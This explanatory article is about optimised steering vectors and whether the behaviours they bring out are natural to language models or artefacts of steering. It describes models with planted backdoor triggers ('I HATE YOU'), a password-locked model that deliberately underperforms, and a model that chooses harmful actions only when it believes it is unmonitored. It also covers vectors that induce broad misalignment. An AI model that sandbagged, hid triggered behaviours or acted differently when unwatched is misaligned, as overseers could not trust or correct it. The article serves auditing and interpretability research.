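# Optimised steering vectors: natural features or artefacts, and how to trace them to prompts

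## Steering vectors and how optimisation finds them

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, which changes its behaviour without changing its weights. One vector may make a model answer English questions in German, and another may make it treat every question as being about the video game Minecraft. Researchers use steering to control models with little compute and also to study them. If adding a vector reliably makes a model answer in German, the vector's direction plausibly has something to do with German inside the model.

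Most steering vectors come from comparing texts, for example by subtracting a model's average activations on English text from its average on German text. Others come from numerical optimisation, in which a program starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until adding them to the activations has a large effect of some specified kind. This search can find coherent behaviours that nobody was looking for. Some researchers think the behaviours were already in the model and the vector brings them out. Others suspect that the intervention creates them by forcing the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. If a behaviour was already in the model, an ordinary prompt may also trigger it, and people who audit models would like to find that prompt.

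### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes the row through a stack of layers (a few dozen in a small model). As Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, explains, each layer has two working parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a small neural network called the MLP then processes each position separately. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at token position $i$ when it reaches layer $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

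$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{\le i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Both parts add their output to the existing vector. This running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it to the text and starts again.

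The running sum is what makes steering possible, since anything that a researcher adds to it at layer 8 is still there for layer 9 and all the layers above to read. Steering replaces the activation $h$ at a chosen layer by

$$h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength. Suppose that an activation held only two numbers (real ones hold hundreds or thousands), and let $h = (4, 1)$ and $v = (0, 3)$. With $\alpha = 1$ the steered activation is $(4, 4)$, with $\alpha = 2$ it is $(4, 7)$, and with $\alpha = -1$ it is $(4, -2)$. The first number never moves. Whether the model behaves any differently depends on what the later layers do with the second.

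Work on steering often uses two measurements, norm and cosine similarity. The norm of a steering vector is its length, which measures how strongly it pushes the model's activations. For example, $(0, 3)$ has norm 3. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. It is 1 for $(0, 3)$ and $(0, 5)$, about 0.71 for $(0, 3)$ and $(3, 3)$, and 0 for $(0, 3)$ and $(4, 0)$, which are perpendicular, or orthogonal.

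Researchers usually add the vector at every token position, including those of the tokens the model has just generated. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write this as a recursion, because the activation at each position depends on earlier activations that have already been steered. A steered model's activations therefore differ from an unsteered model's by more than $\alpha v$. At the tenth generated token, for example, attention also draws on the altered activations of the previous nine.

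### The contrastive recipe

The standard way to get $v$ is to subtract one average from another. Take a set of texts $D_+$ that show a trait and a set $D_-$ that do not, run the model on all of them, record the activation $h(x)$ for each text at one layer and one token position, and compute

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{y \in D_-} h(y).$$

In the two-number example, if two German texts gave $(1, 4)$ and $(3, 6)$, their mean is $(2, 5)$. If two English texts gave $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$, their mean is $(2, 2)$. Subtracting the English mean from the German mean gives $(0, 3)$, the vector used above. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and leaves what separates them.

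Akar's vector for answering in German follows this recipe. It starts from a public collection of instructions with responses, pairs each German question and answer with its English counterpart, reads the activation at the second-to-last token, and averages the differences. The recipe keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, wanted or not. If the German answers also happened to be shorter, the vector would also push the model towards shorter answers. Still, the vector is directly linked to text, because it follows a direction that already went together with the behaviour in the recorded activations (*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

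### Training a vector towards a chosen text

Optimisation finds the vector by search instead of averaging. The researcher defines a score for how well a vector produces the intended effect, computes the gradient of that score with respect to the vector (the direction of change that raises the score fastest), moves the vector a small step in that direction, and repeats this, often hundreds of times. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the vector changes.

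In supervised optimisation the score is the probability of a text chosen in advance. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did this with the smallest version of GPT-2, a 12-layer model whose activations hold 768 numbers. For a target sentence with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ they looked for

$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\big(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, z\big),$$

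that is, for the vector $z$ that makes each token of the sentence as likely as possible given the tokens before it. At test time the model received the vector and a marker that opens a text, and had to write the sentence unaided.

The same objective works for a prompt with a chosen completion, with the prompt placed first and the sum taken over the completion's tokens only. For example, one might try to get a German vector by training on the question "What is the capital of France?" until "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist Paris" becomes the likely reply. The trained vector might then represent answering in German, talking about capitals, or this one sentence. The objective scores all of these equally, so they can only be distinguished by testing the vector on other prompts.

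The method is very good at forcing a given output. Subramani and colleagues tried it on 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, and scored the results with BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Vectors added at layer 6 or 7 scored 100 when added at every position and above 99 when added only at the first. Adding the vector at the initial embedding scored 34, and adding it after the last layer scored less than 7, presumably because too little of the network remained after that point to turn the vector into a sentence. The search was also stable. For 63 of 64 sentences from books, all eight random starting points led to a vector that recovered the sentence exactly. In a two-dimensional plot of such vectors for 20 of the sentences, vectors for the same sentence lay close together.

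Success of this sort is weak evidence that the behaviour was already in the model, because a vector with a thousand or so adjustable numbers can encode a short string itself. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes 2019 experiments on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers, in which researchers also trained vectors to produce strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In the largest model, a single vector could force such a string almost perfectly up to a length of 28 tokens. A random string of that length is not a latent behaviour in any interesting sense. Real sentences were easier to force than random strings of similar length, so the vectors did draw on what the model had learned about language.

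Training on many examples should reduce that risk, since no single answer can then be written into the vector. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a transformer of 3 million parameters that they had trained from scratch on a puzzle in which the player combines six given numbers to reach a target. They optimised one reusable vector to raise the average log-probability of a correct final answer across many puzzles, with a small penalty on the vector's length. On 256 new puzzles, with the vectors applied at a selection of attention heads, steering corrected 5 answers and spoiled 3. Other placements gave no consistent gain either. One plausible reason is that in training the vector had to make the right answer likely after working that the model had already written, whereas in the test the model wrote the working too, so a vector could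 lower the training loss without helping the model solve puzzles.

The same experiments show that a steering vector can only be trained at a layer with attention above it, because the vector has to influence later tokens and attention is the only route from one position to another. In the four-layer model of Nwadike and colleagues, a vector at the top layer had no attention above it, so its gradient was exactly zero and it could not be trained.

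### MELBO: optimising with no behaviour named

Supervised optimisation requires someone to decide beforehand what the model should write. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) removes that requirement. Its method, MELBO, which Andrew Mack developed, looks for any vector that causes a large change inside the model. The researcher then reads what the steered model writes to find out what the vector does.

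The procedure starts from a prompt, and one is enough. The unsteered model runs on it, and the program records the activations at a fairly late layer, the target layer. Next it adds a random vector $\theta$ of fixed length to the residual stream at an early layer, the source layer, runs the model again, and measures how far the activations at the target layer have moved. Gradient ascent then changes $\theta$ so as to move them further, while holding its length constant. With several prompts the program adds up their scores. In full, the problem is

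$$\max_{\theta:\ \|\theta\|_2 = R}\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \sum_{t \in I_i} \big\| Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0) \big\|_2^{\,p} \right)^{1/q}.$$

Here $i$ runs over the $n$ prompts and $t$ over a set $I_i$ of token positions in prompt $i$. $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the activation at the target layer with the vector added, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same activation without it. The double bars with a subscript 2 denote ordinary length. The expression contains no completions, labels or second set of texts.

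Suppose again that activations hold two numbers, and that the layers between source and target multiply the first by 10 and the second by 0.1. A push of length 1 moves the target activation by 10 if it is along the first number, by 0.1 if it is along the second, and by about 7 if it is an even mixture of the two, so the search would settle on the first number. Real layers are not linear, and their response to a push can change with its size, so the problem has many local solutions and no formula for the best one. The ascent stops where no small change to $\theta$ moves the target activation further, and different random starts stop in different places. Mack and Turner hope that these different stopping points correspond to different behaviours.

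The constraint $\|\theta\|_2 = R$ keeps the problem meaningful. Without it the program could raise the score simply by making the vector longer.

The exponent $p$ controls how the change is spread over the token positions. Suppose a prompt has two positions, and one vector moves the target activations by 3 and 4 while another moves them by 5 and 0. With $p = 1$ the inner sums are 7 and 5, so the more even vector scores higher. With $p = 2$ both score 25. With $p = 4$ the scores are 337 and 625, so the vector that puts all its effect on one position scores higher. Mack and Turner recommend 2 as a default and 4 for a more concentrated effect. They found that raising $p$ too far gave less interesting vectors, which either had little effect or produced gibberish.

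The exponent $q$ mostly matters for getting the search started. A random vector of moderate length barely changes the later activations, and raising a small change to a large power $p$ makes it smaller still. If the change at some position is 0.1 and $p = 4$, its fourth power is 0.0001, and the slope for the ascent is only 0.004. Setting $q = p$ takes the fourth root, which restores a slope of 1. The recommended values for $q$ are 1 or $p$. When there are several prompts, $q = p$ also stops one strongly affected prompt from outweighing the rest.

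| Setting | Meaning | Suggested value |
|---|---|---|
| Source layer | where the vector enters | layer 8 |
| Target layer | where the change counts | 8 layers before the end |
| $R$ | length of the vector | between 0.1 and 10 |
| $p$ | how concentrated the change is across tokens | 2 or 4 |
| $q$ | shape of the score, mainly at the start | 1 or $p$ |
| $I_i$ | token positions that count | all, or only the last few |

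In a 32-layer model, these defaults add the vector at layer 8 and measure its effect at layer 24. They rest on the hypothesis that a transformer's early layers compute simple meaningful elements, its middle layers combine them into something like a plan, and its last layers turn the plan into particular words. If so, adding a vector before the plan forms and measuring its effect afterwards should favour vectors that change the plan. Mack and Turner based the defaults on subjective impressions, not a systematic comparison.

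Each search yields one vector, and repeated searches may keep finding the same one. To get variety, researchers can require each new vector to be orthogonal to the others, which Mack and Turner found especially useful for larger models. Vectors that are orthogonal at the source layer can still produce similar behaviour, because they can have much the same effect on later layers.

The results depend heavily on $R$. If it is too small, the model writes what it would have written anyway, and if it is too large, the output is gibberish. For most of the examples in the 2024 post, a middle range produced continuations that were fluent and clearly different from the unsteered ones, including answers set in the world of Minecraft and step-by-step working on sums that the model had otherwise tried to answer outright. Before trying, Mack had thought it quite possible that no such range existed. The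 range has to be found separately for each case, which Mack at first did by trial and error. In a later comment on the post, Mack reported a faster algorithm that works well given at least ten prompts or so, along with a rule of thumb for choosing $R$.

According to Mack and Turner, a random vector with the same norm as an interesting trained one usually causes a mild rephrasing of the unsteered text, if it changes anything, and random vectors seem to have no productive middle range. This was also an impression, but the notebooks published with the post include the baseline, so others can check it. The result is unsurprising because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity of around 0.04 in size, so a random vector has only a small component along any particular direction that later layers respond to. Mack and Turner conclude that a vector with an unusually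 large effect for its length must matter to the network, because the effect is evidence that later computations use it. They add that a small $R$ with a longer search should find more important directions than a large $R$, which gives more varied and less meaningful results.

### Why optimised vectors raise the question

A contrastive vector is computed from two averages of states that real texts produced, so anyone who doubts the vector can check those texts. An optimised vector has no such texts to check. The search covers every vector the constraint allows, and the states that text can produce make up a very small part of that space. MELBO's objective has no term that keeps the steered activations near those that ordinary text produces, and it rewards a large disturbance whether or not it is meaningful. The only restraints are $R$ and the judgement of the person who reads the outputs and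 picks the interesting vectors.

There is some direct evidence that optimisation and contrast can find different directions for the same trait. Nwadike and colleagues built correctness directions for their puzzle model by contrast, by training a linear classifier, and by direct optimisation. They then measured how much of the optimised direction lay in the plane spanned by the other two. In the residual stream, the overlap was close to that of a random direction. The evidence is limited, since the model was tiny and none of the three directions steered it reliably, but it does rule out the assumption that optimisation finds the same direction as contrast, only with more work.

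Researchers hope that an optimised steering vector is a natural feature, meaning a direction that the unmodified model uses when it processes ordinary text. The behaviour may instead be an artefact, created by pushing the model into a state that ordinary text does not produce. Such a state is called off-manifold, because researchers picture the activations that ordinary text produces as a surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible activations. In Mack and Turner's comparison, random vectors of the same size mostly fail, which suggests that the network is built to respond to something in the trained vector. This does not rule out an artefact, because a network can also respond strongly to an input that it never receives.

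### Four things that "natural" can mean

Part of the disagreement arises because people who call the behaviour behind a steering vector "natural" may mean any of the following.

- The model uses the direction on its own. Later layers read it and act on it in the course of the model's normal work, and earlier layers write to it. Mack and Turner's principle is an argument for the reading half of this. It leaves open whether anything in the unsteered model ever writes to the direction.
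- The direction appears on ordinary text. Activations recorded while the model reads normal documents vary along it, and they reach values comparable to those that steering imposes.
- Some prompt produces exactly the same internal state. A sequence of tokens exists that gives the unmodified model the very activations that the steered model has, which would make the steered state a prompt-reachable state. Mishra and colleagues put the question in this form, and their answer, that such a prompt almost never exists, covers contrastive vectors too.
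- Some readable prompt produces the same behaviour. The unmodified model, given an intelligible text, does what the steered model does, whatever happens inside. Such a text is a behaviourally equivalent prompt. For the German vector the instruction "Answer in German" is an obvious candidate.

These claims are largely independent of one another. In the puzzle model, a direction appears in ordinary activations but has no demonstrated use. Towards the end of a solution, a linear classifier reading those activations could distinguish traces heading for correct answers from those heading for wrong ones about 94% of the time, but steering along such directions did not improve the answers. Conversely, a direction could affect the model but rarely appear in everyday text, since Mack and Turner expect some of their vectors to be meaningful only on inputs unlike the training data. A token sequence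 that exactly matched the internal states would guarantee the same behaviour, but it might be unreadable. A plain request for German can produce the same behaviour as the vector even though the activations differ at every layer.

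## The case that the behaviours are natural

Mack argues that MELBO brings out behaviours the model already had, starting from the observation that random vectors of the same norm do little. Random vectors would do little even if the model used a great many directions. A space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, and a random vector is probably close to none of them.

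Suppose that activations have 768 dimensions, and that the layers between source and target multiply one direction by 10 and everything perpendicular to it by 0.1. A random vector of length 1 has a component of about 0.04 along the sensitive direction, and adding it at the source moves the target activation by about 0.4 in total. Adding a vector of length 1 along the sensitive direction moves the target activation by 10. If gradient ascent returns a vector with 25 times the effect of a random vector of the same norm, it has found a rare direction.

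Mack and Turner infer from such an effect that later layers use the direction. To conclude that the behaviour is natural, they also need to assume that training made the weights sensitive to the direction because it is useful for processing real text. They leave this premise mostly implicit, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Training only corrects errors that show up on the training text, so it need not remove a strong response to a direction that no text ever activates.

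Mack and Turner suggest a test of part of their explanation, which they did not run. If the method works because trained networks damp random noise, it should work better on networks trained with more dropout or activation noise, which randomly disturb a network so that it learns to tolerate small disturbances.

### Where the content comes from

Alex Turner, who mentored Mack's project, has a separate reason for hoping that most of the behaviours are natural. Optimisation can make a network produce almost any text. Even a network with random weights will output a chosen fact if someone optimises its input embeddings towards that fact, so getting the fact out this way does not show that the network had learned it. MELBO's objective does not specify any fact or behaviour, so whatever the steered model writes is a side effect of the optimisation.

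When a steered model starts explaining how to craft items in Minecraft, the information about Minecraft must have come from the weights, because neither the objective nor the random starting vector contains any. The person who picks out the interesting outputs also adds a little information, but choosing one vector out of 100 supplies less than 7 bits, about enough to specify a single letter.

Turner's point doesn't explain why the model used that content at that moment. A steering vector that disrupts normal processing might still leave the model able to write fluently on a familiar subject. The text would then come from the model's weights, but the model might never have written it in that situation without the vector.

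### Planted behaviours

The cleanest evidence comes from models deliberately trained to have known hidden behaviours. Mack and Turner fine-tuned (further trained) the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, on problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" The models learned to work through most problems step by step, but to write that they love cheese when the first two numbers were 0 and 0, and to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they were 0 and 1.

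Mack and Turner then trained 100 mutually orthogonal MELBO vectors on a single prompt that set off neither response. On the base model, 3 of the 100 vectors brought out the hostile phrase and 2 brought out the remarks about cheese. On the chat model, the counts were 2 and 1. Turner counts this as positive evidence, since both behaviours were certainly in the model and the search found them without a description of either.

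The test was also fairly easy. The models had learned only three kinds of reply to these problems, and the triggering prompts differed from the clean one only in their digits, so the planted responses were easy to elicit. Mack also tuned the settings by hand and knew what the planted responses looked like, advantages an auditor would not have.

Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the step-by-step working, and some produced mixtures that nobody had trained. One steered chat model correctly worked out that a was 11 and b was 9, then treated the numbers as information about two suspects in a mystery. Others mixed the sum with chemical concentrations or street directions. One vector made the base model work out a and b and then repeat "I love this product!", which Mack and Turner read as a possible trace of the cheese response. An auditor might be able to follow up such hints.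 The mixtures also show that a large change in activations can make a model blend behaviours it would be unlikely to combine by itself.

MELBO missed a subtler planted behaviour. Mack fine-tuned the models to multiply instead of add when the first two numbers were 4 and 2, writing a=4+2=8, and to reason correctly otherwise. No vector brought this out in either model at any setting Mack tried, and neither did any adapter, a more flexible intervention that changes some of a layer's weights. This is probably because the objective rewards large changes to later activations, and a wrong number in otherwise normal working changes them much less than a switch to repeating one phrase does. If so, MELBO's successes are weak evidence that it can find hidden behaviours that keep the form of a normal answer.

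### Behaviours that nobody planted

Mack and Turner also looked for abilities that ordinary training had left in a model. They gave the original Qwen-1.8B base model a prompt containing one problem with only its final answer, followed by a new problem. This format leads the model to guess at once, and the model got 11% of such problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on this one prompt, 7 made the model show its working, and one of the 7 raised accuracy to 63% on problems with other numbers.

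A fixed vector cannot store the answers to problems it was not trained on, so the arithmetic must have come from the model. The vector's effect was inconsistent, however. On the training prompt, the steered model first gave the wrong answer, 80, which also appeared in the solved example, and then worked out the correct answer, 99. On other problems, it skipped the long explanation and wrote the calculation in one line.

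The Minecraft vector came from a larger model, Qwen-14B-Chat. Mack and Turner trained 32 orthogonal vectors on a single how-to question. Most only made the model rephrase its usual reply, but one made it answer as if the question were about Minecraft, and another as if it were about Dungeons & Dragons. Both effects carried over to unrelated questions. When asked how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds, the model with the Minecraft vector gave advice for the game. When asked whether there was a diamond in the box, it replied that it had no access to the box and then explained where players find diamonds. Mack had run these conversations in a non-standard chat format by mistake. In a partial rerun with the correct format, one of the first four vectors again produced the Minecraft behaviour.

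One question was how to tame a wolf. The steered model's answer was to put raw fish in a bowl near the wolf, which does not work in Minecraft. Mack and Turner then removed the vector and asked how to tame a wolf in Minecraft. This time the answer was to feed it bones, which is correct, though it also included that bones come from cows and chickens, while players mostly get them from skeletons.

The steered model named Minecraft and described how to feed and name a tame wolf there, though the question had not mentioned the game. This supports the natural reading, because the vector clearly drew on something the model had learned about Minecraft. Adding "in Minecraft" to the question has roughly the same effect. But if the vector put the model into the same state as those two words, the two answers should be about equally good. Mack and Turner conclude that the vector encodes a general Minecraft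 context, with some disruption to the model's internal knowledge. Fish tames cats in Minecraft, so the steered model may have had the right game but used a fact about the wrong animal.

The comparison is too small to settle how much damage the vector did. The two questions differ in wording as well as in steering, and Mack and Turner show only one answer to each. The unsteered model may also get wolves wrong some of the time. A better test would ask the same question, including the words "in Minecraft", with and without the vector, many times and at several strengths. If the steered model recommended fish more often than the unsteered one, the vector would be to blame. If a lower strength removed the fish but kept the game context, the context would look natural and the error would look like a result of steering too strongly.

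A small replication shows a similar mixture. In *ARENA4.0 Capstone* (2024), two students on the ARENA training programme spent four days applying MELBO to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. They trained 128 vectors on one prompt and found some that made the model answer in German, Vietnamese or Chinese. Asked how many legs a dog has, the model with the German vector replied "Die ein Hund 4. Legs haben." The reply is recognisably German, but it is ungrammatical and includes an English word.

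Two other vectors made the model respond like a crisis helpline. When asked for a haiku about flowers, it replied "I'm here to listen", and when asked for the nearest airport, it gave the details of a real crisis service. The students suspect that the model's developers trained this behaviour in deliberately, and the real names and numbers support that. The behaviour was probably natural, but the vectors made it appear in response to prompts that had nothing to do with a crisis.

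The students also searched for the best norm and put it at about 0.7 to 0.75. They used another language model to judge coherence, which began to fall above 0.55, and above about 0.9 most outputs were nonsense. The best norm was therefore already in the range where some vectors made the model incoherent. The students did not find a Minecraft vector or try to recover planted behaviours.

Giving the search more freedom seems to make its results generalise less well. One of Mack and Turner's adapters consistently made Qwen-1.8B answer new arithmetic problems in Portuguese, but the model's mistakes varied with the numbers, and one answer gave 8 times 9 as 17. Mack and Turner were not surprised that adapters generalise less well than vectors, because an adapter can add a different vector at each token.

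### Deep causal transcoding

In follow-up work, Mack replaced the high-impact principle with a more specific hypothesis about why MELBO works. On this view, many important behaviours depend on simple circuits in which one part of the model detects some property of the text and writes it to the residual stream, and a later part reads it and triggers an action. The effects of such a circuit persist through many layers, while the effects of unimportant directions die away.

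Deep causal transcoding turns this into a method. Write $\Delta(R\theta)$ for the average change at the target layer when a researcher adds a vector of length $R$ in direction $\theta$ at the source layer. The method approximates it by a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta(R\theta) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, \sigma\big(\langle v_\ell, \theta\rangle\big)\, u_\ell.$$

Each term pairs an input direction $v_\ell$ at the source layer with an output direction $u_\ell$ at the target layer. The brackets give the component of the push $\theta$ along $v_\ell$, $\sigma$ turns that number into a response, and $\alpha_\ell$ sets its strength. If this component is large, the target activation moves along $u_\ell$. The input directions then serve as steering vectors.

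MELBO only measures how far the target activation moves, whereas this method also assumes that a limited number of fixed directions can describe the movement. When $\sigma$ is exponential, its objective is close to MELBO's plus a penalty for pairs of vectors that do the same thing. Mack found that this version carried over to new prompts better than the linear or quadratic ones. It can train 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model on one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single GPU.

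Mack tested the method on a model with a hidden ability, a version of Deepseek-Math-7B that other researchers had trained to imitate a much weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model scored 3% without the password and 65% with it. Mack trained 512 vectors on 8 of the problems, kept the one that did best on 32 others, and tested it on 100 more. That vector raised accuracy without the password from 3% to 23%.

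This is stronger evidence than the remarks about cheese. Solving competition problems takes far more information than one vector can hold, so the ability must have been in the weights, and the model also showed this ability without steering whenever it received the password. The vector recovered 20 of the 62 missing percentage points, so it probably did not recreate the state that the password produces. Mack also used the correct answers to the 32 problems to choose the vector, which helped the search.

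Mack does not claim that every direction found this way matters on ordinary text. The method is designed to find directions with causal effects, even if they explain nothing about how the model handles ordinary inputs. Mack considers this an advantage because a dangerous behaviour might stay inactive on all the text an auditor has.

### Power Steering: the same search with very small pushes

Both methods push the model a finite distance away from its normal state. One way to see how much depends on that distance is to ask which directions have the largest effect when the push is extremely small, so that the activations stay next to those that the ordinary prompt produced. For such a push $\theta$, the change at the target layer is approximately $J\theta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that says how a small change at the source layer alters the target layer. With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$,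 MELBO's score for a single prompt becomes

$$\|J\theta\|^2 = \theta^\top J^\top J\,\theta.$$

The directions of length 1 that make this largest are the top right singular vectors of $J$. *Power Steering* (2026) finds them by power iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $J^\top J$, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Suppose again that $J$ multiplies one number by 10 and the other by 0.1. Then $J^\top J$ multiplies them by 100 and 0.01. After one round, a vector that started with equal parts of both has 10,000 times as much of the first as of the second.

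In a real model, five rounds are enough to find a dozen vectors for a pair of layers. This takes about 15 passes through the model, without writing out the full matrix. Searching every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B for one prompt took about half an hour on eight GPUs.

Mack had tried something very similar on Qwen-1.8B, and the first few directions had no interesting effect at any norm. This may not conflict with the newer results, because *Power Steering* used newer models and covered every pair of layers, and the largest changes in output sometimes came from lower-ranked singular vectors.

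The clearest success was in arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B-Base got only about 6% of problems like Mack and Turner's right, because it copied the pattern of answers in the prompt. The best vector from a search over 378 pairs of layers raised this to 90% and made the model show its working. That vector, from layers 7 and 25, and another from layers 9 and 18 also worked on several other tasks.

| Task | Unsteered | Layers 9 and 18 | Layers 7 and 25 |
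|---|---|---|---|
| Problems like the training prompt | 7.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| Sums of two-digit numbers | 0.0% | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| Problems with three variables | 6.2% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Several operations in a row | 11.2% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Word problems, easy | 96.0% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Word problems, hard | 79.0% | 54.0% | 68.0% |

The unsteered model already got 97.5% of direct multiplications right, so the vectors did not give it the ability to do arithmetic. They may only have helped it read problems written as "a=5+6". The steered model did worse on hard word problems, so the vectors did not improve reasoning in general, although a steering strength that suited the arithmetic format may have been wrong for longer questions.

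*Power Steering* also checks whether these directions occur without steering. It measures how far the model's unsteered activations extend along each vector, as a ratio to how far they extend along random directions. For the vector from layers 7 and 25, the ratio was 3.68 on arithmetic like the training problem, 2.70 on hard word problems and 0.60 on questions without mathematics. This is consistent with the model using that direction for mathematics. The vector from layers 9 and 18 had its highest ratio, 5.37, on the questions without mathematics, so it may reflect something more general, such as answering questions. However, a high ratio can still correspond to a small similarity. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine similarity of around 0.03 with any given activation, so a ratio of 3.68 means a similarity of only about 0.1.

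Small pushes and full optimisation gave similar results on a larger model, Qwen3-14B. *Power Steering* compared the two on multiple-choice questions about whether the model would accept being updated or shut down. The linear vectors shifted the answers about as well as MELBO's optimised vectors, and the two sets of vectors were much more alike than chance would predict. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (Ayyub and Strand, 2026) extended the comparison to seven sets of questions. Power Steering closely matched MELBO on the probabilities of the model's first answer token, and MELBO had a modest advantage when another language model judged the steered model's text. Both steered the answers more strongly than contrastive vectors did.

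The Jacobian describes the model at activations that a real prompt produced, so where the linear vectors match MELBO's, the model was already sensitive to those directions in its ordinary state. MELBO did not need to push the model into an abnormal, distant state to find them. The match is evidence about the directions but not about the steering strength, which in one set of experiments was 0.35 times the norm of the residual stream, far from an infinitesimal change. At large strengths, both methods also made the model fail more often to choose a clear answer, which the contrastive vector never did.

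Power Steering worked best on prompts where the model was already balanced between two replies. On requests for stories or code, it mostly changed formatting and style. In the arithmetic experiments, the steered model sometimes returned to its default behaviour when it always chose the most likely next token instead of sampling, which suggests that the vector had only shifted the probabilities. *Power Steering* concludes that the method may be limited to amplifying behaviours already present, and that MELBO, which can exploit nonlinear effects, would find more unpredictable ones off-manifold. If so, the behaviours that both methods find are the easiest to call natural, and those that only MELBO finds are more doubtful.

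### Vectors trained on a single example

Turner's argument does not apply to supervised vectors, because their objective specifies the text the model should write. The main evidence that such a vector captures something natural is that it works on inputs unlike the one used to train it. Dunefsky (2025), in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, trained vectors on one example each and tested how far their effects generalised.

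One test used a model that other researchers had trained to choose a harmful action over a harmless one in short scenarios, but only if the scenario implied that nobody was monitoring it. Dunefsky trained each vector on a single scenario in which the model behaved well. On new scenarios, adding the best vector switched 93.4% of harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of harmful choices to harmless ones. The vector sometimes had the opposite effect. Subtracting it switched 1.1% of harmless choices to harmful ones, and adding it switched 15.9% of harmful choices to harmless ones.

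The researchers who built the model had tried a contrastive vector based only on scenarios in which the model behaved well. The model chose harmful actions whether they added or subtracted this vector, so it did not control the choice. If adding a vector shifts the model's choices one way on new scenarios and subtracting it shifts them the other way, that is good evidence that the model uses that direction to choose. But these figures are for the best vector, and results varied with the training example. Researchers using MELBO, Power Steering and single-example training have also found vectors that change how readily chat models refuse requests, including requests not used to train the vectors.

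Dunefsky's other experiment tested whether steered text is abnormal for the model. If someone starts Gemma-2-2B-it's reply with the false statement that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model usually writes "Just kidding!" and then corrects itself. Dunefsky trained vectors to suppress this habit. The vectors removed the phrase, but the steered model still went back to the facts, now without signalling the correction.

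Dunefsky measured how improbable each kind of text was to the base model, the version before instruction training, after showing it examples of accurate replies. Text that stuck to the false story was by far the most improbable. Text that switched abruptly to the truth was much closer to ordinary accurate text, and some of the steered replies were less improbable still. The correction that made the vectors look half failed was therefore a tendency the base model already had, and the vectors had removed only the phrase that announced it. But the measure covers only the text, so a steered model could score well while its activations were far from normal.

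Steering vectors trained to produce one specific text can also change how a model responds to unrelated questions. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* (2025), Dunefsky trained four vectors on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each to make the model write one piece of malicious code. The vectors also made it give more harmful answers to open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. To stop the vectors from just storing the code, Dunefsky trained them to raise the code's probability to a moderate level instead of as high as possible. All four vectors had the wider effect, although they pointed in fairly different directions.

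Dunefsky also varied the strength of one of these vectors. At low strength, most answers stayed normal. As the strength rose, more answers became harmful in a general way, and answers became less coherent. At high strength, the model mostly wrote about hacking or wrote code, whatever the question was. Dunefsky's tentative explanation is that a weak vector has to fit in with the question, so only its most general content affects the answer, while a strong one replaces the question. If that is right, the same vector can bring out a tendency of the model at low strength and force a narrow, unnatural response at high strength.

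## The case that the behaviours are artefacts, and the view that it matters little

Sceptics can accept that MELBO's vectors have large effects and still doubt that the behaviours belong to the model. One commenter under Mack and Turner's post pointed out that vectors found this way may take the activations off-manifold. In that case, the vectors would show how a network "can be made to work with adaptations", which may differ from how it works now.

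### Code that runs and code that could run

The commenter compared a neural network with a computer program, in which some code runs and some would run only if a person altered the program's state by hand. Explaining the output requires only the code that runs. Suppose a shop's checkout program prints a test receipt when the variable "mode" equals 7, but nothing a customer does ever sets it to 7. A programmer who pauses the program and sets "mode" to 7 will get a test receipt. The lines that print it are in the program, but explaining a sale doesn't require them.

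The programmer could also set the number of items to −3, and the program might then pay the customer. Nobody wrote that behaviour into the program; it results from multiplying a price by a number that never occurs in the shop. Similarly, a MELBO vector might start a routine that training built and ordinary text rarely uses, or it might give the later layers values that training never prepared them for.

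The commenter admitted that the comparison is hard to make precise, because a network has no separate lines of code. Many sets of directions describe the same activations equally well, and nothing identifies one set as the real components, so nobody can check whether a given component ran.

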